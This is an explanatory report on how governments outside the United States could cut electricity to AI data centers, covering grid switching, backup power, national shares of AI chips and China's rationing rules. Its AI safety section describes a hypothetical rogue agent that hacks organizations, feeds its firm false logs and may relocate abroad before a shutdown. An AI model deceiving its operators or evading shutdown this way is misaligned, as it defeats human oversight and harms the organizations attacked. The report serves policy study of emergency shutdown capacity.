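# How governments outside the United States could cut power to AI data centers

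## How electricity reaches a data center and what a power cut involves

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that run around the clock. Those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold thousands of specialized chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes single projects that approach one gigawatt (GW) of demand. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most data centers buy their electricity from the public grid, which governments nearly everywhere own, license or regulate. A government that wanted to stop AI computing in an emergency could therefore try to cut the power.

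Governments already sometimes limit or cut supply to large customers, almost always because electricity is short. Lawmakers wrote most of these powers to prevent blackouts, without AI in mind. A government might therefore be physically able to disconnect a data center but have no legal authority to do so when the grid has enough power.

### From the power plant to the chip

All the power plants on a grid feed a shared pool of electricity. A plant's owner can disconnect it, but that won't stop a data center, because other plants make up the difference. Electricity from the plants enters the transmission grid, the network of high-voltage lines that carries it over long distances. A company or agency called the transmission operator runs this network and keeps supply and demand equal from second to second. Its staff instruct power plants, substations and large users from a control room called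 a dispatch center.

A substation is a fenced yard where lines meet and transformers lower the voltage. The lines end at circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt the full current. Each breaker usually has a disconnector beside it that opens a safe gap once the current has stopped. On a modern transmission grid, dispatchers can open most of these breakers from the control room. Past the substation, lower-voltage lines run to most homes, shops and factories. A distribution operator runs those lines and controls their breakers, some remotely and others by sending a crew.

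A data center's size mostly determines which of the two operators serves it. *Power from the grid*, a university textbook, describes the usual American arrangement: a large user asks the local utility for service, and the biggest may also have to apply to the regional grid operator. Ireland sets a fixed threshold of 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center is nearly the same as 20 megawatts. According to EirGrid's *Demand connections*, a site that expects to draw less than that applies to ESB Networks, the distribution operator, and a larger one applies to EirGrid, the transmission operator. One rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to Mughees and colleagues. If cooling and losses add another 10 to 20 percent, only 70 to 95 racks reach the threshold, so any sizable new AI data center in Ireland is EirGrid's customer.

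At the edge of such a site, control of the equipment passes from the grid to the customer. EirGrid's *Policy Statement on Options for Connecting Customers to the Transmission Network* (2022) describes the layout. The substation belongs to ESB, the state-owned utility that owns Ireland's transmission equipment. The customer's high-voltage compound is next to it, across a security fence, and contains the customer's disconnector and the transformer that lowers the voltage for the site. None of the customer's equipment may stand in the substation, so the grid's side has its own switch, which dispatchers can open without the data center's cooperation.

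The data center's operator controls everything inside the site's fence. According to Mughees and colleagues, electricity there passes through switchgear that connects the site's different power sources, then an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), then a power supply in each rack, and finally small regulators that lower the voltage to below one volt for the chip. The UPS matters most in a power cut. In the common design, power always flows through the UPS, so when grid supply fails, its batteries keep the computers running without interruption while generators start.

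### Cutting off one site and not its neighbors

If a 200 MW data center has its own bay, meaning its own set of switches, in a transmission substation, a dispatcher can open that bay and cut off only the data center. EirGrid allows several versions of this connection. A new customer's substation can be at the end of a dedicated line, in which case opening the line cuts off only that customer. It can also be looped into the middle of an existing line. The dispatcher then has to open the right breaker, because the existing line still has to carry power between the substations at either end.

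A hypothetical 8 MW data center shares an ordinary distribution line with a clinic, a cold store and 3,000 homes. The only breaker that the distribution operator can open remotely is at the head of the line. Opening it takes seconds but cuts off everyone on the line. To disconnect only the data center, a crew has to drive out and open the switch at the site, which might take an hour or two. The operator could avoid the drive by installing load control equipment at the site beforehand, which can remotely reduce or disconnect a single customer's supply.

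The same difficulty arises inside a data center that houses both AI and other important computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalog of ways for countries to check on one another's AI work, includes unplugging a whole data center from both its primary and its backup supply, but warns that this would do wider damage in such a building. The alternative it lists is to unplug particular chips or servers while the rest of the site stays on, which a dispatcher can't do because it requires people inside the building.

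Very large sites raise one more problem, even on a line of their own. When a big load vanishes (load meaning the electricity being drawn at a given moment), power plants go on producing for it briefly, and the surplus speeds up their generators. The grid's frequency rises everywhere at once. Mughees and colleagues give the standard approximation for how fast this starts:

$$\text{rate of rise} = \frac{\Delta P \times f_0}{2 \times H \times S}$$

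Here $\Delta P$ is the lost load, $f_0$ the normal frequency, $S$ the combined rating of the spinning generators and $H$ their inertia constant, the number of seconds their kinetic energy could supply full output. For a 2 GW campus on a 60-hertz grid with 30 GVA of generators and an $H$ of 4 seconds, the formula gives a frequency rise of about half a hertz per second. The detailed simulation gave 0.456. The rate doubles on a grid half that size, so an operator on a small grid would have good reason to disconnect a gigawatt campus in steps or lower generation at the same time, either of which adds minutes. The effect is mild on a huge grid. When about 3.9 GW of data-center load dropped off the eastern North American grid on 22 July 2026, the frequency peaked at only 60.092 hertz.

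### How to judge a cut

Three measures describe how well a cut works. *Speed* is the time from a government's decision until the targeted computers stop. *Completeness* is the share of the targeted computing that stops and stays stopped. *Selectivity* is how well the cut avoids disconnecting other customers. Completeness is the easiest to overestimate. If an order covers five equal sites and one has its own gas plant, opening all five grid switches stops 80 percent of the computing. If the owner of another site gets its connection restored two days later, completeness drops to 60 percent.

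Speed breaks down into a sum:

> time to stop = time to authorize + time to pass the order + time to open the switch + time the site runs on backup power

The stages of a power cut can differ greatly in length, as an invented case shows. At 9:00 a minister decides that a certain data center has to stop. The law requires a judge's approval, and the time to authorize is four hours because of the hearing. The ministry then calls the transmission operator, whose staff call back to verify the order and look up which bay serves the site. Passing the order takes 20 minutes. A dispatcher opens the breaker in one minute. The data center switches to batteries and then to diesel generators, which have fuel for 30 hours. The computers stop at 19:21 the next day, more than 34 hours after the decision.

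A faster switch would not shorten the total time, and a standing legal power would save a few hours. An order that also covers the generators would help most. If staff at the site shut them down within ten minutes of the cut, the total falls to about four and a half hours. A site with on-site generation, meaning a power plant that can supply it in normal operation, may be able to keep running indefinitely after the cut.

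In Northern Virginia, faults on high-voltage lines have made many data centers switch to backup power at almost the same moment, about 1.5 GW of them in July 2024 and the 3.9 GW already mentioned in July 2026. Mughees and colleagues stress that the grid lost this demand while the protected computers could keep running on local supply. American officials have since relied on the same fact. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a federal order in October 2026 authorized moving large users onto their backup power if needed. This is a sensible way to relieve the grid but almost useless for stopping a computation.

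### Refusing, rationing and disconnecting

News reports about governments "restricting power to data centers" can describe quite different measures. The mildest is a connection restriction, which means refusing to connect new users or setting conditions on connecting them. RMI's *Understanding large load interconnection* explains that before connecting a large user, grid operators check whether lines and substations can carry the extra load and what upgrades it needs. A regulator can add its own tests. According to the Oireachtas (2022), Ireland's parliament, the country's regulator told both grid operators to prioritize data centers by location, on-site generation and ability to reduce demand. A connection restriction limits how much computing a country will have in three years but cannot stop a computation that is running today, although a government could use the connection contract to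 require a remote switch for later use.

Rationing is an administrative order that limits how much power listed customers may draw, or when they may draw it. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland*, a law firm's briefing, describes one form. When an electricity shortage causes a declared emergency on the Irish grid, EirGrid can instruct ESB Networks to seek reductions from customers, and ESB Networks can order customers to use less. The AI Now Institute, an American policy group, wants cities and utilities to keep a similar right to limit or cut off power to data centers so that homes stay supplied in a heat wave. Both measures are meant to protect the electricity supply and are unrelated to dangerous AI.

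Whether rationing stops a computation depends on how much power is cut. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports a trial on 256 AI chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. In a reenactment of a 2020 California grid emergency, software lowered the cluster's power by 15 percent and then by a further 10, and the AI jobs stayed within their agreed service levels. The cluster was small and ran a chosen mix of jobs, but other data centers under a 25 percent cut would probably also slow or postpone some work and keep the rest going. Only rationing down to zero, which amounts to disconnection, would stop everything.

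The remaining measure, disconnecting a named site, is the only one aimed directly at a running computation. It stops the computation once backup power is also gone, but the effect is more like a pause, because developers save the state of a large training run at intervals to recover from failures. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) calls this practice widely used. If the last save was an hour old when the power failed, the developer loses an hour of work and can resume when supply returns, or at another site that has a copy of the saved state and enough chips.

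### The AI safety case for cutting power

People who worry about losing control of AI have taken an interest in electricity because a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is fixed in place and connected to power lines, while a model can be copied across a border in an afternoon. A breaker also cuts the power whether or not the software in the building is working as intended. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that governments need emergency shutdown capacities, for instance against a rogue AI in a data center or a large AI-run cyberattack. Its three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The paper describes shutting down an AI confined to data centers as technically fairly simple. Power cuts could also be useful in diplomacy, because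 outsiders could verify a shutdown from a site's power draw if they knew what power generation the site had, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

In June 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that the UK lacked the capability to "pull the plug" in an AI emergency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Sobel proposed an amendment with the campaign group ControlAI that would let ministers acquire last-resort powers to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them. Cutting the electricity would be only one way to carry out such an order.

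Barnett and colleagues, who support the proposals, say that if an AI had spread to personal computers, stopping it might not be technically possible, and that shutting down parts of the grid is one of the desperate options left to study. The most skeptical account is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by the political scientist Jeff Colgan at Brown University. It puts grid disconnection last of six steps, after monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, having the data center's operator switch off the site, and forcing network companies to cut its connections. The group considers grid disconnection the least precise and most costly step. Their example is a middling case in which a firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organizations while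 feeding the firm false logs, and the model's original developer cannot switch it off.

Even there, Colgan and colleagues conclude, American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. That finding covers only the United States and depends largely on American law, but their other objections apply anywhere. Authorities have to find the machines first, and running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. The site may have backup power, and the agent may have access to computers abroad. If the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work, and the 34 hours in the invented case above would give it a great deal of time to do so.

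Private generation could make cutting grid power even less effective. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) examines off-grid supply for American AI sites, whose developers are trying to avoid slow grid connections. Some governments are also encouraging private generation. Irish rules, summarized in Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026), require a new data center to have generation equal to 100 percent of the power it may draw from the grid, which protects households from shortages. If that generation is on site and has fuel, it could also keep the computers running after EirGrid disconnected the data center.

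## How much AI computing each grid supplies

A government can cut power only to computing that runs on its own grid. Two measures of that computing are the electricity all the country's data centers use in a year and the capacity of its AI chips. Electricity use is given in terawatt-hours (TWh); a steady load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year. Chip capacity is given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The electricity figure includes servers that run e-mail, banking and video, so a country can rank high on it and have little AI computing.

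### Electricity used by all data centers

American data centers used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, close to 40 percent of the world's total, according to Energy Institute figures reported by Canary Media. That is an average load of about 36 GW. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimated only 256 TWh for the United States and put China second with 74.4 TWh, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. Other reported totals for China in 2025 are about 193 to 196 TWh, more than two and a half times as high. China's average load could therefore be 8.5 GW or 22 GW. The estimates probably differ partly because analysts have to decide which buildings count as data centers and estimate the electricity use of those that don't publish it.

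Total data-center electricity use is also a poor guide to AI because the AI part grows much faster. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that electricity demand from all data centers rose 17 percent that year. Demand from AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent, according to Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. Europe is one of the three largest regions for data-center electricity, along with the United States and China, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but it has few of the world's AI chips.

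Ireland's 82 data centers used 17 percent of the country's electricity in 2022, and the IEA thought in early 2024 that the share could approach a third by 2026, according to an article on the site techyes. Almost none of the 2022 electricity can have gone to running chatbots, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year.

### Where the AI chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates national shares of chip capacity from customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so these records cover most of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new capacity reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026,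 according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same study. China's share is higher by number of chips, at 18 percent, but many of its chips are weaker models.

Older estimates of China's share are higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated from a list of individual clusters that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, warned that the Chinese numbers covered only verified systems and were lower bounds. The list still gives China a larger share than the customs records do, probably because it also missed many American machines.

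Smuggling complicates any estimate that relies on customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. It estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all Chinese capacity, which puts the total near 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 percent, not far from the customs figure.

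The EU, Britain, the Gulf and the rest of Asia all fall within the remaining 18 percent. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that cites Epoch AI, gives the EU less than 5 percent. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to contain less computing power than one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives no percentage for Britain but calls its role marginal, like those of Germany and Japan.

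Data centers of every kind in the Gulf had a combined capacity of about 1 GW in 2025 and are expected to reach 3.3 GW by 2030, according to Introl's *The Middle East's trillion-dollar bet on AI infrastructure*, a post on a vendor's blog. The United Arab Emirates has announced a single campus of 5 GW.

The chips are spread very unevenly across the rest of Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy knew of no major operating site in South Korea, while Malaysia has one of the largest in the world, the Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru. It came fifth in a recent Epoch AI ranking, with 473 MW of IT power (power for the computers alone). The four sites above it were all American, and at least one more American site has since passed it.

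### China's computing hubs

The Chinese government has been steering data centers toward places with plentiful electricity. Its "East Data, West Computing" program has eight national computing hubs with ten data center clusters, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The Beijing region, the Yangtze delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong coast and the Chengdu-Chongqing area have hubs close to large populations. The other four hubs are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Introl describes the west as rich in renewable energy, land and natural cooling, but short of customers and skilled staff. Distance adds a small delay to every response, so the western hubs are better suited to training and storage than to services that must respond instantly.

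Official Chinese statistics measure AI computing capacity in exaflops, each equal to a billion billion operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a government-backed conference that put the country's capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025. An H100 performs about a million billion operations per second at the same 16-bit precision, so the official total equals about 800,000 H100s. That is less than half of the 2 million implied by the smuggling estimate. Six months of construction separate the two figures, and official statistics may leave out smuggled chips.

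Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, a western site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, contains about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 MW of IT power. The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW, Epoch AI estimates. It has about seven times Horinger's power but 18 times its computing, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Disconnecting 100 MW of computers would stop about 48,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger and 118,000 in Memphis. Measuring power cuts in megawatts therefore overstates how much computing a Chinese cut would stop compared with an American one.

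### Training, serving and ordinary cloud work

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers put them on one campus or on a few campuses connected by very fast links. Serving a model, which means answering its users, is much easier to spread out, because each request needs only a small group of chips and a company can run copies of the model in many countries. Ordinary cloud services such as databases, websites and file storage run mostly on conventional processors.

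A power cut affects training and serving differently. Cutting power to one site can halt an entire training run once the backup power runs out. If the site only serves a model, the cut shuts down some copies of it, and the company can send users' requests to other sites with spare capacity.

The five largest AI data centers known to Epoch AI are all in the United States, so most frontier training probably happens there too. It is difficult to be more exact, because analysts can measure a building far better than they can tell what it is computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates a site's size from satellite images. Analysts count the cooling units outside, infer each unit's capacity from the size and number of its fans, and then calculate:

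$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server and IT overheads}}$$

For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But neither formula accounts for what the chips are doing, and a campus that trains a frontier model can look the same from above as one that recommends videos. AI companies also rent much of their capacity from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret, so Epoch AI sometimes cannot determine who uses a site or how much of it they use. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably does not go to the frontier labs.

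The public data are also incomplete. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power, and the group estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. If the missing sites are similar, the world total is about 34 GW, and the Nusajaya campus would be 1.4 percent of it. But the missing sites are probably not very similar, because the database is mostly American and Epoch AI acknowledges that it could miss many sites below 100 MW, which together could be significant.

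Ireland falls largely into that gap. Suppose a company refits two halls of a 40 MW cloud data center outside Dublin with AI chips. The refit may add no new building that would appear in satellite images, and the site's total draw may stay within its existing connection. EirGrid or ESB Networks would know how much electricity the site used, but meter readings don't show whether it went to AI chips or web servers. An Irish minister who wanted to know how much AI computing a cut would stop would probably have to ask the companies.

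Irish data centers most likely run ordinary cloud services, along with some AI models for European users, and do little or no frontier training. This is an inference from the size of the industry before 2023 and from how little AI capacity analysts have found anywhere in Europe. If it is right, cutting power to all Irish data centers would disrupt many ordinary services for each AI system it stopped.

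### What a cut in one country could stop

Cutting power to every AI data center in China would stop about 10 percent of the world's AI computing, or 15 percent if the older estimates are right. The same cut across the EU would stop less than 5 percent. If every government outside the United States acted at once, they would stop about 28 percent of the capacity acquired since 2022, because the other 72 percent is in the United States. These figures assume that no backup or on-site generation would keep any of the data centers running.

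Growth elsewhere would soon make up for the loss. The Stanford HAI report finds that world AI computing capacity has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022. If China's 10 percent disappeared and construction elsewhere continued at that pace, the time $t$ in years until the world regained its former total would follow from

$$0.9 \times 3.3^{t} = 1$$

which gives about 0.09 years, or a month. For the EU's 5 percent it would take about two weeks. Construction might not continue undisturbed after such an event, but even a delay several times longer would be short for a measure this drastic. A government that hoped to slow AI worldwide would achieve very little by cutting its own power, unless the United States joined in.

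The prospects are much better against a particular AI system, and they depend more on where that system runs than on the country's share of the world's AI computing. Horinger has less than half a percent of the world total, but if a dangerous training run used only that site, disconnecting it and its backup power would stop the whole run, for a completeness of 100 percent. If a company instead served a model from ten equal sites, with eight in the United States, one in Ireland and one in Malaysia, the Irish government could stop a tenth of the service.

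Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The American share by location is nearly the same, but it covers different machines, because these companies own data centers abroad and other firms own some of those in the United States. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it operates, and warn that neither connection alone gives a government control. A government that hosts an American company's data center can disconnect that building but not the company's sites in other countries. The US government might be able to order the company to shut down a model everywhere without cutting power abroad.

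*Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that customers rent many of these machines remotely, so users can be in a third country. Malaysia could be asked to cut power to a site in Johor because of a model whose developer has no staff there.

The share of AI computing outside the United States may not change much by 2031. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that writes scenarios for Europe's future, assumes that China will then have about 15 percent of the world's AI computing, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent. If so, governments outside the United States could together stop about 31 percent of the world's AI computing, compared with 28 percent now.

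## How an order travels from China's government to a customer's switch

The Chinese state owns nearly all of the country's grid, so the central government would not need a private grid owner's consent to cut off a data center. It could pass the order down through either the grid companies' dispatch centers, which keep the grid stable, or the government departments that decide who gets less electricity in a shortage. But the central government's rationing rules apply only during shortages, and they leave the choice of customers to provinces and cities.

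### Three grid companies

State Grid, the largest grid company, serves more than 1.1 billion people in 26 provincial-level regions that cover about 88 percent of China's land, according to Fortune's *State Grid*. China Southern Power Grid supplies Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. Fortune's *China Southern Power Grid* (2026) reports nearly 300 million users there. The central government owns both companies. The State Council's commission for state assets acts as Southern Grid's investor, according to China Services Info's *China Southern Power Grid (CSG)* (2019).

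The third company, Inner Mongolia Power, belongs to the government of the Inner Mongolia region. In a plan for reforming the power sector, the regional government describes it as the only provincial-level grid company in the country (内蒙古自治区, 2016). It serves eight western prefectures over 720,000 square kilometers, about twice the area of Germany, while State Grid runs the eastern part of the region. Huawei's Horinger data center is in the western part, so an order to disconnect it would go to Inner Mongolia Power.

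Of the eight national computing hubs, five are on State Grid's territory and two, Guangdong and Guizhou, are on Southern Grid's. Small local companies also supply some areas. *电网企业名单*, an undated and probably old official list of grid companies, has 14 of them besides Inner Mongolia Power, including one in Shenzhen. Still, it should be easy to find out who supplies a given address, because the national rules on supply areas, *供电营业区划分及管理办法*, allow only one supply organization in each area. Unlike EirGrid, the big Chinese companies run both the high-voltage grid and most of the local lines.

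### Five levels of dispatch

A Chinese regulation on dispatch sets two principles, uniform dispatch and hierarchical administration, according to the summary in UNEP's *Regulation on the Administration of Power Grid Scheduling*. The hierarchy has five levels, with State Grid's national dispatch center in Beijing at the top. Below it are regional centers that each cover several provinces, then provincial, prefecture and county centers. A prefecture is usually a large city with its surrounding counties. Southern Grid runs its own hierarchy from Guangzhou. Each center has to follow instructions from the one above it.

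Higher-level dispatch centers generally control higher-voltage lines. A large campus on a 220-kilovolt (kV) line may therefore come under provincial or prefecture dispatchers, and a small data center on a 10 kV line under a city or county center. The national supply rules, *供电营业规则*, require every user to obey the grid's unified dispatch.

Passing an order down the levels takes time. In *基于重大活动保供电的多级联合调控管理模式探索*, 杨, 刘 and colleagues (2018), mostly State Grid engineers, argue that the usual arrangement of separate province, prefecture and county centers struggled to respond fast enough when a major event needed secure power. They describe a joint procedure linking the three levels, which State Grid used for the G20 summit in Hangzhou. The procedure was meant to keep important customers supplied, but the same delays would affect an order to cut one off. A standing instruction naming the site,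 substation and breaker would avoid some of those delays.

Cutting grid power to a data center can also require opening more than one breaker. According to 王, 许 and 刘 (2026), data centers in Shaoguan, the Guangdong hub's main cluster, get power from two substations over two physically separate lines, and supply switches automatically from one to the other after a fault. If a dispatcher opened only one line, the site would switch to the other and keep its grid power. The same grid company owns both lines, so opening both is simple for someone who knows about them.

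### What Beijing leaves to the provinces

The Load Management Measures (国家发展改革委, *电力负荷管理办法（2023年版）*, 2023) set the rules for how an order passes through the government. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued them. They took effect on 1 October 2023 for five years and replaced the 2011 rationing rules, which were in force during the power shortages of 2021.

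The NDRC oversees load management nationally but has little part in any particular round of rationing. Each province's power department draws up an annual plan with the provincial grid company, obtains the provincial government's consent and reports the plan to the NDRC and the National Energy Administration. City and county departments, rather than the NDRC, then specify which customers must cut their power use and by how much. When a shortage comes, the provincial department reports to the provincial government, then decides when to start the cuts and informs Beijing.

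Beijing could also give an order outside the procedure. The central leadership appoints the heads of provinces and of the two big grid companies, and a provincial governor who received a clear instruction from the State Council would probably act on it without first consulting the Measures. But the order would need another legal basis, such as an emergency statute, and the staff would have no rehearsed routine for it, because their twice-yearly drills, held before summer and before winter, cover rationing in a shortage.

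### Rationing under the 2023 Measures

China officially calls rationing "orderly power use". Under the Measures, a province may ration only if a foreseeable shortage remains after extra generation, purchases from other provinces, emergency dispatch and demand response, in which customers agree to use less in return for payment.

The annual plan has to identify cuts equal to at least 30 percent of the area's record load, in six steps of 5 percent. A province with a record load of 100 GW therefore has to find customers who can together give up at least 30 GW, in steps of 5 GW. If it is 8 GW short of power, it needs the first two steps. A province that can't reach 30 percent has to list all of its load except the protected uses. A data center without protected status would then be on the list even if no official had considered it individually.

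The plan must balance supply and demand by three methods in a fixed order. It first moves electricity use to other hours, then reduces or interrupts it at peak times, and only then restricts some users' demand, partly or completely. The Measures also forbid officials to abuse restrictions in ways that disrupt normal production and life, which would make it awkward to use a rationing plan as a cover for shutting down a particular company.

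As a shortage approaches, the province and the grid company publish a color-coded warning. Blue means a shortage of less than 5 percent of current maximum demand, yellow 5 to 10 percent, orange 10 to 20 percent, and red 20 percent or more. The grid company then makes a plan for each day and notifies the customers on it at least one day ahead, by telephone, text message or other means.

That notice alone rules out ordinary rationing as a quick way to stop a computation. It would also give the data center's operator a day to fill the fuel tanks, save the state of a training run and copy it to another site.

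The duty to give notice has two exceptions. The first applies when extreme weather, a natural disaster or another event beyond anyone's control makes the shortage larger than the plan can handle. Power departments then have the grid company prepare a wider emergency plan, which needs the provincial government's consent. The second applies in a grid emergency, when the company sheds load, meaning it disconnects customers in the order set by an existing list to keep the grid from collapsing.

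Load shedding is the quickest route in the Measures, and dispatchers can use it without asking a minister, but only in a grid emergency such as a power shortage or a storm. The load-shedding list would give them no authority to act against an AI system that had escaped its developer's control unless the system attacked the grid itself.

The Measures' rules on disobedience come closest to allowing a cut aimed at one named site. If a customer on the plan doesn't reduce its load enough, or uses more than its limit, the authorities order it to comply. If necessary, the grid company can then reduce the customer's load remotely, and the customer bears the consequences. In serious cases that may endanger the grid, the company reports to the government and stops the supply. A data center that ignored a rationing order could lose all its power this way, but the government would first have to issue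 a valid order.

Another rule requires company-owned coal-fired plants and emergency standby generators to run as much as dispatchers require during a shortage. It is unclear whether this covers a data center's diesel generators, since "emergency standby generators" may refer mainly to reserve power plants. Either way, the rule favors local generation, while an order to stop AI computing would have to shut it down.

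### Whether data centers are protected

The Measures list uses that a rationing plan should protect and others that it should restrict. The protected list includes:

- emergency command centers, the main party, government and military bodies, and users such as broadcasting, telecommunications, transport and prisons that matter for national security and social order
- hospitals, schools, financial institutions and places that host major public events
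- water, heat and energy supply
- homes, irrigation and fertilizer production
- key national projects and military industry

For mines and makers of dangerous chemicals, it protects only the load whose loss could cause serious injury or damage.

The restricted list starts with projects built in breach of the rules and companies in industries that the state is phasing out or limiting. It continues with companies whose energy use per unit of product exceeds mandatory limits, decorative lighting, and other users with high consumption, high emissions and low efficiency. Neither list names data centers, so local officials have to fit them into categories written for other users.

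Telecommunications is the category that data centers fit most naturally. China Mobile and China Unicom both run large data centers, and it would be hard to cut power to these without affecting networks that the list plainly protects. Chinese regulators also license renting out data-center space as a telecommunications service, so other commercial operators could argue that they qualify. A company that trains models in its own building and sells no such service would have a much weaker argument. The list also ties telecommunications to national security and social order, so an official could reasonably decide that phone networks qualify and a hall of AI chips does not.

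Whether a data center can claim the protection given to finance depends on who uses it. A bank's own data center almost certainly shares the bank's protection. If a commercial operator rents two halls to a bank and six to an AI company, the grid company still has one customer with one electricity account. The operator could cite the bank to ask for protection for the whole site. An official who refused would have to work out how to cut power to the AI company's halls without cutting it to the bank's.

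The term "key national projects" could cover the largest sites. In their article on Shaoguan's two supply lines, Wang Yibo and colleagues call the coordination of computing and electricity a key project of China's new infrastructure. 肖 (2026), in *时代的选择，算电协同发展的现实约束与破解之道*, reports that the Government Work Report of March 2026 also includes very large AI computing clusters among new-infrastructure projects. This is strong political support, but neither statement classifies a particular cluster as a key national project for rationing. A data center in one of the eight national hubs would have a good claim to that status, while one that a private company built elsewhere would have a weaker one.

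Cities add their own categories. Shenzhen also protects companies at key links of important industrial and supply chains, a category that could easily include a supplier of AI computing. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) gives priority to strategic emerging industries in its rationing plan for the winter of 2024–25, and has each district draw up a white list of customers whose supply it will secure.

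A data center could also end up on the restricted list. In a notice on energy inspections (上海市经济信息化委, 2026), the same commission orders checks of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks against mandatory limits on energy use. Guangdong's grid company expects 10,000 standard racks to add about 25 MW of load, so 800 racks would add only about 2 MW, and the inspections would reach almost any serious AI site. A site that failed could count as a company above its energy limit, and the Measures restrict such companies.

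Officials are probably most inclined to protect the data centers with the most advanced AI, because these sites are new, efficient and politically favored. An old and wasteful server hall is more likely to lose power in a shortage. But protection in a rationing plan only guides the officials who write the plan. A higher authority with another legal basis could still order a protected site to be cut off, and nobody would have planned or rehearsed the cut.

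### Shenzhen's plan for 2026

Shenzhen, the technology center next to Hong Kong, is in Southern Grid's territory. 深圳市发展改革委's *深圳市2026年电力负荷管理实施方案* (2026), the city's load management plan, shows how a local government fills in the details of the national rules. The plan divides 30 percent of the city's record load of 24.01 GW, or 7.2 GW, into six levels of 1.2 GW each.

The customers fall into two main groups. Ordinary factories with steady and fairly small loads take turns closing, and while closed may use only the power they need for safety. Customers that have to run continuously but can temporarily reduce their load cut back at peak times. The second group includes the city's hundred largest industrial companies and commercial users.

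| Level | Shortfall | Factories that take turns closing | Customers that run continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 1.2 GW | paid, voluntary reductions | paid, voluntary reductions |
| 2 | 1.2–2.4 GW | closed up to 2 days a week | cut by at least 20% |
| 3 | 2.4–3.6 GW | closed up to 3 days | cut by at least 30% |
| 4 | 3.6–4.8 GW | closed up to 4 days | cut by 30%; may have to close for a day |
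| 5 | 4.8–6.0 GW | closed 5 days | cut by 40%; may have to close for a day |
| 6 | 6.0–7.2 GW | closed 6 days | cut by 40%; may have to close for a day |

A data center fits the second group much better than the first. If Shenzhen put a 100 MW site in that group, the site would lose 20 to 40 MW at peak hours on its assigned days, which would probably slow its work but not stop it. The site might have to close for a day only from level 4 on, when the city was short of more than 3.6 GW. Shanghai's plan is similar. Its first four levels generally cut no customer's power by more than half, and customers get at least three days' notice of the two deeper levels.

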